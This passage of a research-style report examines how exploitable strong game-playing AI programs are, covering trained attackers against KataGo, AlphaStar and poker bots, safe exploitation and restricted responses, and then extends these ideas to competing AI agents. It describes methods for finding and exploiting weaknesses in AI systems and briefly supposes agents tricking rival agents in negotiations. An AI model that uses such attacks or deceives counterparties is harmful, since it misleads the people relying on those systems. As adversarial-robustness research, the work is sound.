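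DeepMind tested parts of the league in smaller experiments on one map, with both players using the same type of army. Adding exploiters improved the main agents' Elo ratings and the league's relative population performance, which compares two groups when each chooses its best mixture of members. DeepMind used this comparison to measure exploitability, but it only detects weaknesses that the agents being compared can exploit. Self-play alone also produced a high Elo rating, but those agents did worse against their own earlier versions.

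AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server, though some people still beat them. They played under anonymous accounts, which made it hard for opponents to prepare, so their record is weak evidence of what a determined specialist could do. An earlier version had an obvious weakness, which the professional player MaNa exploited in a live game in January 2019 after losing five games to other versions. He repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of the program's base, and its whole army kept turning back to deal with them, which gave him time to build a winning force.

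### OpenAI Five's public matches

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. It trained mostly against its latest version and sometimes against earlier ones, without dedicated exploiters. In April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in a version of the game with a limited choice of characters. OpenAI then let the public play against it online for four days. It won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%.

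The program's 42 losses were to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. These teams reportedly avoided large fights, where the program was very strong, and attacked poorly defended buildings in several parts of the map at once.

A program that wins 99.4% of its games can still be highly exploitable. If a method beat the program half the time but teams used it in only one game out of 100, it would add just half a percentage point to the program's loss rate. The public event was still a better test than two games against champions, because thousands of teams could look for weaknesses and retry promising ideas.

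### An automated search for weak positions

Researchers can also search for situations that a program handles badly, instead of training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) uses one such method, MADRID, to test TiZero, a strong program for a football simulator.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas and sorts starting situations by which area the ball is in. For each area and each of several reference programs, it stores the situation with the highest regret found so far, where regret measures how much better the reference program would do than TiZero in the same situation. It repeatedly takes a stored situation, changes it slightly, plays it out and keeps the new version if the regret is higher. Because it keeps examples from all over the pitch, it can find many different weaknesses, whereas a trained attacker may settle on one that works. Samvelyan's examples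 include situations where TiZero has trouble with the offside rule.

However, MADRID chooses where the players and the ball start. A real opponent would have to reach the same situation from kick-off while TiZero played against it. The search can therefore show that TiZero makes mistakes, but not how exploitable it is over a full match. The search could still be useful for training, much as KataGo's developers started some of its practice games from positions with rings.

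### New attackers against population-trained agents

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested whether training against a wider range of opponents makes an agent harder to exploit. They trained a main agent against a population of opponents that were learning to beat it and differed only in their random initialization. They then fixed the main agent and trained new attackers against it. They usually trained five main agents this way, and three attackers against each.

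In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Victims trained by self-play for 25 million steps, and attackers needed fewer than 15 million on average to start beating them, though some victims were much harder to beat than others. Attackers needed almost twice as many steps to start beating a victim that had trained against 80 opponents.

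This improvement took about 2 billion training steps across the victim and its 80 opponents, while an attacker needed fewer than 30 million to win more often than it lost. Czempin and Gleave argue that this much training may still be worthwhile if the defender can limit how often attackers play against the program. They also point out that extra self-play is usually of little use once an agent has stopped improving, while extra opponents at least make the attack take longer.

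The advantage didn't last when the attackers trained for up to 50 million steps. On average, they eventually beat the population-trained victims, but their results against the self-play victims got worse after about 20 million steps, possibly because training against those victims was less stable. Which victims look more robust therefore depends on how long the attackers train.

The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks. Only one player knows which is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching. Czempin and Gleave could not train a successful attacker until they let the players send each other symbols, which an ideal player would ignore. If the victim had trained against a population of opponents, the attacker then needed at least as much training as the victim to outperform it. Training the victim against two opponents worked as well as training it against 16, perhaps because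 the game has only a few broad strategies. This fits the idea behind the theorems on population size, that some games need many more opponents than others.

It isn't clear how many opponents a program would need in Go or StarCraft. Agents that differ only in their starting points may also learn similar strategies, so adding more of them might do little to expose rare weaknesses.

### Keeping self-play from cycling

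A program can also approach an equilibrium without a population. Rudolph and colleagues describe a method called magnetic mirror descent, in which the learner chooses its next strategy to maximise

average result − α × D(new, reference) − (1/η) × D(new, current)

D measures how different two strategies are, and α and η control the weight of each penalty. The reference is often random play. The first penalty then discourages the learner from becoming predictable, and the second discourages it from changing too much at once.

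In the disc game, ordinary self-play circles the unexploitable point at the centre. If the reference is at the centre, the first penalty pulls the learner inward, and it spirals into the centre if its steps are small enough. In most games the equilibrium is away from the reference, and the learner settles on a compromise between getting a good result and staying close to the reference.

DeepNash, a DeepMind program, used a related method to learn Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent. The program learned by self-play while staying close to a reference strategy, then made the result its new reference and repeated the process. In theory, this leads towards an equilibrium. DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games against people and 97% of its matches against other programs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to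 be a game changer*. It also reached the top three on Gravon, an online Stratego site.

Google DeepMind (2022) presented that ranking as a sign that DeepNash was hard to exploit. But KataGo's trouble with rings didn't show in its ratings. DeepNash's training method is a better reason to expect low exploitability, though the method's theoretical guarantee doesn't extend to a neural network that learns from a limited number of games.

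Researchers from several American universities have since built a stronger Stratego program, Ataraxos, which combines self-play with search during games. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) call it vastly superhuman in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. In July 2025, Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one against Pim Niemeijer, whom Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) describes as a four-time world champion. It also won 39 games and lost two against leading players at the world championship, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026).

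The match lasted three weeks, which made it a harder test than a single sitting because Niemeijer could study the program for weaknesses between games. But he played only 20 games, while the cyclic attacker played about a million against KataGo.

### Exact tests in smaller games

Rudolph and colleagues compared these methods in five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. One is a dice game with bluffing, and the others are versions of noughts and crosses and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They trained 7,000 agents in all, trying 50 combinations of settings for each of seven methods and then repeating the best five with new random starting points.

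PSRO did poorly in most of the games, although some of its runs found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex. The neural form of fictitious play had approached an equilibrium in a small poker game in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), but here both it and DeepNash's method usually did worse than three general-purpose self-play methods. These three methods, one of which was magnetic mirror descent, all encourage random play and limit the size of each update.

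These results are strong evidence that a program doesn't need a population to become less exploitable in games of this kind. They don't show that populations are useless, because Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original version of PSRO and trained each agent for only 10 million steps. In preliminary experiments, all the methods kept improving beyond that point.

It's also uncertain whether the same approach would have prevented the ring attack in Go. Random play is essential when a player has to hide information, but KataGo lost because its network misjudged an unusual kind of position. Self-play with more randomness might reach such positions more often, or might still miss them.

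Straka and colleagues tried self-play without a population in Generals.io, a much larger game in which armies spread across a partly hidden map. They saved computation by training only on the quarter of decisions whose results differed most from the network's predictions. To play, they used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 updates. They suggest that this average may retain skills against opponents that the latest version no longer meets. It was consistently stronger than the latest version after the first few thousand updates. Unlike the average in fictitious play, it combines networks instead of choosing between strategies, so the theorem about falling exploitability doesn't apply.

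The agent finished first in ten consecutive weekly rankings on a public server and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first of these players had 256 games to look for a weakness in a program that did not change, far more than Niemeijer had against Ataraxos. But none of these opponents had trained specifically to exploit the agent.

### Losing a game without being exploitable

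In fog-of-war chess, players see only the squares that their own pieces can move to. They win by capturing the opponent's king, and get no warning when their own king is under attack. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, the first program to reach superhuman level in this game.

Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen. Before each move, it samples up to a few hundred of them, builds a tree of continuations, and uses a form of regret minimisation to look for an equilibrium in that tree. It keeps expanding the tree and improving the strategy until time runs out. Stockfish evaluates the positions at the ends of the branches as if both players could see the whole board.

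The program beat the world's top-ranked player 16–4 over two days, with a night in between for the player to study the first ten games. It also won 97 of 100 games against other people. But a beginner playing White could occasionally beat it in two moves:

1. White moves the c-pawn forward two squares, and Obscuro does the same with its d-pawn.
2. White moves the queen to the left edge of the board, where it attacks the black king along a diagonal. Obscuro can't see the queen and pushes its d-pawn again.

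In a sample of 10,000 games that Obscuro played against itself, ten ended within six moves a side, all because one player had failed to guard its king against a queen on the left edge of the board. Black risks such a loss when it opens with the d-pawn, because White's queen may then be able to capture the king. Obscuro rarely takes this risk, opening with the d-pawn in only 0.9% of its games as Black. But always guarding against the queen would make it predictable and give up opportunities elsewhere. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of the ten losses could be part of perfect play, like a poker bluff that an opponent happens to call.

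White scored 57.5% in the 10,000 games, so a plan for White must score above roughly that to exploit the program. Suppose a player always brings the queen out early, wins 1% of games immediately and scores 50% in the rest. The total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 50.5%, which is worse than normal play. A real beginner would score far less in the longer games. The ring attack on KataGo was an exploit because it won nearly every time.

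None of this establishes that Obscuro has low exploitability. Its search leaves out some positions that could matter in theory, and it chooses among at most three moves. With that limit, it scored 70.2% against a version that randomised more freely, but the limit might also make it easier for a specialist to predict. Obscuro won all 1,000 games against a player that moved at random, but this is weak evidence of how it would do against a specialist.

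### Which programs faced a dedicated attacker

The known published evidence for the large games comes almost entirely from match results.

| Program or agents | Direct test for weaknesses after training | Main evidence of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag and Simple Push agents | New trained attackers | Results against training opponents |
| Agents in Rudolph and colleagues' five games | Exact best responses | Matches between methods |
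| AlphaStar | No trained attacker | Ranking against people |
| OpenAI Five | No trained attacker, but open to public challenge | Matches against people |
| TiZero | Automated search for weak positions | Matches against other programs |
| DeepNash | No trained attacker | Matches and ranking |
| Ataraxos | No trained attacker | Matches against champions |
| Generals.io agent | No trained attacker | Matches and ranking |
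| Obscuro | No trained attacker | Matches against people and programs |

AlphaStar faced attackers during training, but it could learn from their attacks. Training an attacker against the finished program would be a different test, because the program could no longer adapt.

Such tests may now be affordable. Infobae reports that training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash at current prices. If an attack took 14% as much computation as the original training, as the cyclic attack on KataGo did, it would cost about $1,100. The actual cost could be much higher because Ataraxos also searches during games, and an attacker might need to play against it millions of times.

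## When a weaker specialist can beat a rival near the limit of skill

An attack on a champion program could cost as little as $1,100, by the rough estimate for Ataraxos, so any weaker competitor could apparently afford one. But the attacks on Go programs took place under conditions that a real competitor may not have. A weaker specialist can expect to beat a stronger rival only if five things are true.

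| What has to be true | Best evidence for it | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The rival has a large weakness | Attackers trained against Go programs | Nearly solved games, such as limit hold'em |
| The specialist can afford to find it | Computing costs of those attacks | Contests that nobody can simulate cheaply |
| The rival stays the same long enough | Programs in use with fixed settings | Rivals that make repairs or learn during play |
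| The specialist can use the weakness when it counts | Wins by programs and people at normal settings | Deeper search by the rival, or a single attempt without rehearsal |
| Nobody defeats the specialist first | Matches against the target alone | Tournaments with many opponents |

The Go experiments met all five conditions, partly because the researchers chose the setting.

### Finding a weakness near the limit of skill

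A rival "near the limit of skill" could be close to perfect play or only close to the best play achieved so far. A weaker specialist can't consistently beat a nearly perfect player. It can win 60% of games only if the rival's exploitability is at least 0.2, and the solution to limit hold'em has an exploitability close to zero. But a specialist can beat a rival that is only the best so far, as KataGo's losses showed.

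Wang and colleagues argue that KataGo had to have weaknesses, because perfect play is unattainable in a game as complex as Go. They expected these weaknesses to be hard to find, since self-play tends to remove the easy ones. Even a rare mistake can be a large weakness, so the main doubt is whether a specialist has the resources to find one.

Wang and colleagues wrote several simple attacks by hand, but none worked well once KataGo could no longer pass too early. The attack that succeeded took about a million games of training. They also found that retraining the attacker against a network trained on rings took more computation for each gain in win rate. They think that much more training on rings might mean that attacking KataGo takes too much computation, although a later retrained attacker needed only a few hundred GPU-days.

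The specialist can play a million training games because computers play Go quickly and losing has no consequences. This method would be useless if each attempt took a week or if a failed attempt alerted the rival.

### Access to the rival

The Go attackers relied on querying KataGo's network both in training and during matches, which anyone can do with a published program. A competitor that keeps its program private and enters it only in official matches reveals much less to an attacker.

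Poker research suggests how much observation an attacker might need instead. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, recorded how limit hold'em programs acted in each situation, then calculated a best response to those patterns. They usually recorded 5 million hands, though 1 million gave reasonable results. At one hand a minute, 5 million hands would take about nine and a half years of continuous play, and 1 million would take nearly two. The method also requires the program's private cards from every hand, including hands it folded, when an opponent would not normally see them.

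The kind of hand mattered too, and the researchers recorded each program against a simple opponent that called and raised equally often because this produced a wide range of betting sequences. They needed considerably more hands when the program played itself or a near-equilibrium opponent. A rival's official matches probably have the same drawback, since strong players seldom lead each other into the unusual situations where a weakness might appear. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) describes the success of opponent modelling in such games so far as quite limited, and proposes an algorithm whose estimate approaches the opponent's true strategy, but only under certain assumptions.

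A specialist without access to the rival can train on a similar program, but the attack may not carry over. The cyclic attacker won only 3.5% and 6.1% of its games against two Go programs it had not trained on. In the poker experiments, each of seven programs had a best response made for it, and these responses won only 7 of their 42 pairings with the other programs in the group. Four of these wins were within a family of three programs that used the same method. Two programs in that family differed only in how long the calculation had run, yet the best response to the first won about 30% less against the second than the best response to the second did.

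People used the ring attack against other Go programs much more successfully because they understood the plan and could adjust it. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could learn an attack on a public system and use it against a private one. This only works if both systems have the same weakness, which is more likely if their developers trained them in similar ways.

### A single attempt

An attacker that wins 3.5% of games will almost certainly lose a single game, but it has about an even chance of winning at least once in 20 independent games. Repetition therefore helps a poorly prepared specialist when one win is enough and losing carries little penalty, but not when the contest goes to whoever wins more games.

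A weaker player can also win a short contest by luck. Zhang and Sandholm point out that even a perfect player of fog-of-war chess would sometimes lose to an opponent that moved at random. Luck matters less in longer contests. A player with a 20% chance of winning each game has only about a 6% chance of winning a best-of-five match. A single upset is therefore weak evidence that the winner has found a flaw in the stronger player's play.

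The rival could also save its deepest search for important games. One attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained won most of its games against the hardened version of KataGo when KataGo used 512 visits a move, but very few when it used 4,096. The specialist might not need to search more in response, since Wang and colleagues found that the cyclic attacker did best with between 128 and 600 visits a move.

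### Rivals that adapt

Wang and colleagues assumed that the victim would stay fixed, which they say is common for deployed models. But if a rival's developers learn of an attack, they can often train the rival to stop it, as KataGo stopped the original attacker after training on ring positions. Developers of a specialist who expect such a repair should keep the attack secret until the match they most want to win.

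Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a defence in which the program keeps learning during an attack. The attacker would then no longer have a fixed target, but it could still exploit the updates if it could predict them. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always makes the throw that would have beaten its opponent's last one. After the opponent throws rock, the player throws paper, so the opponent throws scissors. The player then throws rock, and the opponent throws paper. The opponent wins every round after the first, whereas a player who threw at random would break even on average.

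A leader with more resources can also attack its own program before anyone else does. It can use the network's internal weights, which the Go attackers could not. Suppose the program has ten serious weaknesses, and each attack finds one of them at random. If the leader runs 20 attacks and repairs everything it finds, a weakness an outsider has already found has about a 12% chance of surviving. With 100 weaknesses, the chance is 82%.

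An outsider who can train against the repaired program is in a better position, because any remaining weakness is enough to beat it. Even with only ten weaknesses at the start, there is a 79% chance that at least one remains after the leader's 20 attacks. These figures assume that every weakness is equally easy to find and that repairs never create new ones.

KataGo's repeated losses to new kinds of ring suggest that it has many weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure. A leader with far more computing power than its challengers might be able to do this, but nobody knows how many attacks would be enough.

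### The price of specialising

If a specialist plays only its target, its results against other opponents don't matter. In a knockout tournament, however, the cyclic attacker would probably lose to an ordinary player long before it met KataGo. A competitor may also not know which opponent it is facing, or whether that opponent has changed since they last played.

Johanson and colleagues developed restricted Nash responses for this situation. They start with a model of the opponent and assume that it is right with probability p. The rest of the time, the opponent can play anything, and the specialist can't tell which case it is in. An equilibrium of this modified game gives the specialist a strategy that maximises

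p × gain against the model − (1 − p) × worst-case loss

where both amounts are relative to the value of the game.

Take the earlier rock-paper-scissors player who throws rock half the time. The best ways to exploit this player at different levels of risk include:

| Chance of rock, paper, scissors | Average gain against the rock-heavy player | Loss to an opponent that exploits the strategy |
|---|---|---|
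| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.33, 0.43, 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The third strategy earns two-thirds of the largest possible gain with a third of the risk. By the formula, a player should choose the first strategy if p is below 2/3, the third if p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always throw paper if p is above 8/9. A specialist should therefore commit to a full best response only when its model is very likely to be right.

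The same pattern appeared in limit hold'em. One program, A60, was a failed attempt at an exploitative player and had large weaknesses. The table shows the results of three strategies against A60 and a near-equilibrium program, in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Against the near-equilibrium program |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −620 |
| Restricted response to A60 | +582 | −45 |
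| Near-equilibrium program | +93 | 0 |

The restricted response won over six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did, and it lost far less than the full best response did against a strong opponent. The researchers chose p so that the restricted response would have an exploitability of about 100 in a simplified version of the game. They proved that no strategy with the same exploitability or less can win more from the model.

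Restricted responses to each of the seven programs won 36 of the 42 pairings with programs other than their target, while full best responses won 7. None of the counter-strategies beat the near-equilibrium program, though none was made for it. The method limits the losses that come from specialising, but it does not help against an opponent with no weakness to exploit.

The researchers also built programs that chose among four counter-strategies during a 1,000-hand match, based on how well each was doing. Against two unfamiliar opponents, a program choosing among restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program did, while one choosing among full best responses did poorly. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling extended this work by using observations of past play to build counter-strategies that hold up when those observations are inaccurate or incomplete.

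### Exploiting an opponent without taking a risk

A stricter approach is safe exploitation, in which a player tries to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) studied when a player can do this in repeated games.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player cannot exploit anyone safely, because the only strategy with no risk gains nothing from any opponent. In poker, some mistakes, such as calling with a hand that cannot win, lose money even against an equilibrium player. If an opponent's mistakes have already given a player an average gain of two chips, the player can later risk up to two chips trying to exploit them and still keep the overall guarantee. Only the average value of the mistakes counts, because winnings from lucky cards do not provide the same protection.

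These methods have worked in small games with a known equilibrium. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) extends the idea to players that have only an approximate equilibrium, as in large games such as no-limit hold'em. Deceptive opponents remain a danger. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) notes that most earlier methods achieve either safety or reliable exploitation, but not both.

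### AlphaExploitem

A player that can recognise its opponent does not need to specialise in advance. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a poker agent to recognise its opponent from earlier hands in a match. One part of the agent's network summarises each completed hand, and another combines the summaries into a description of the opponent. Separate parts process the current cards and bets. The agent trained against strong versions of itself, a wider range of its past versions, and weak hand-coded players, such as one that nearly always raised and another that nearly always folded.

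The researchers tested it on Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two rounds of betting. They then hid the earlier hands from the same agent to measure how much seeing them helped. Results are in big blinds per hand.

| Game and opponents | With the record | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, opponents from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, new opponents | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Leduc, opponents from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
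| Leduc, new opponents | 1.16 | 0.52 |

In Leduc, access to the record of past hands roughly doubled the agent's winnings, even against players it had never faced. A similar agent that trained only against strong versions of itself won about 0.5 from the opponents in the third row. Knowledge of past hands can therefore help a player exploit habits it did not train on, at least in small games.

The agent also nearly broke even against an equilibrium player in Leduc, which Murgoci and colleagues take as a sign that it had kept its basic strength. But breaking even against an equilibrium player is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit, since a player that always chooses rock does the same in rock-paper-scissors. A stronger test would use an attacker that played badly in a particular way for many hands, then exploited the agent's adjustments.

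All but one of the weak players kept the same habits throughout a match. The exception was a Kuhn player that switched every 50 hands between reckless betting and constant folding. The results therefore support the idea that one program can combine general skill with specialisation, but they are not evidence that a weaker program can beat a very strong one this way. A leader could use the same method to exploit a specialist.

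### From games to competing AI systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that open-ended tasks will probably be even harder to secure than Go. A Go program faces only legal moves, whereas a system that reads messages or browses the web must handle a much wider range of inputs. Image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and they warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences.

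This is a good reason to expect other AI systems to have serious weaknesses, but a weaker reason to expect a less capable rival to win by exploiting them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. These experiments do not test long-running rivalries between AI systems, so what follows is inference from games.

Real contests often have no fixed rules, and one side's gain need not be the other's loss. For example, when two companies' AI agents negotiate, the stronger one could walk away, ask a person to check the terms or refuse to deal with the other company again. An agent that tricks its rival into one bad agreement might lose more from future deals than it gained. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, study how to act on a prediction about an opponent in games where both sides can gain or both can lose. Their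 agent weighs its confidence in the prediction against how much risk it is willing to take.

The lack of fixed rules can also help the attacker. A defender can't practise against every possible move if nobody can list them, and the minimax theorem doesn't guarantee an unexploitable strategy outside two-player zero-sum games.

How much a repair helps depends on how much damage the attacker does first. Suppose a small trading system finds a way to take 1% of a larger rival's starting capital each day. If the rival fixes the problem after three days, it has lost 3%. If it started with ten times the specialist's capital, it still has over seven times as much. Greater resources help less when the first successful attack does damage that the leader cannot undo, as in Go, where one captured ring can turn a winning position into a lost one.

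The negotiation tournament between language models offers some evidence from a setting closer to this kind of rivalry. The small model that learned to copy successful requesters did better against unfamiliar holders, but got almost nothing from a holder trained to refuse. This suggests that skill at exploiting others can carry over to new opponents and that targeted training can block it. However, the small model never searched for a particular rival's weaknesses.

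A closer test would train a weaker negotiating agent against a copy of a stronger one, then have it compete with the stronger agent for money over many deals. Researchers could vary whether the weaker agent had access to the copy, whether the stronger one could learn between deals, and how large a budget each had. If the weaker agent kept winning after the stronger one had time to adapt, that would be much better evidence about AI rivals than another win against a fixed Go program.
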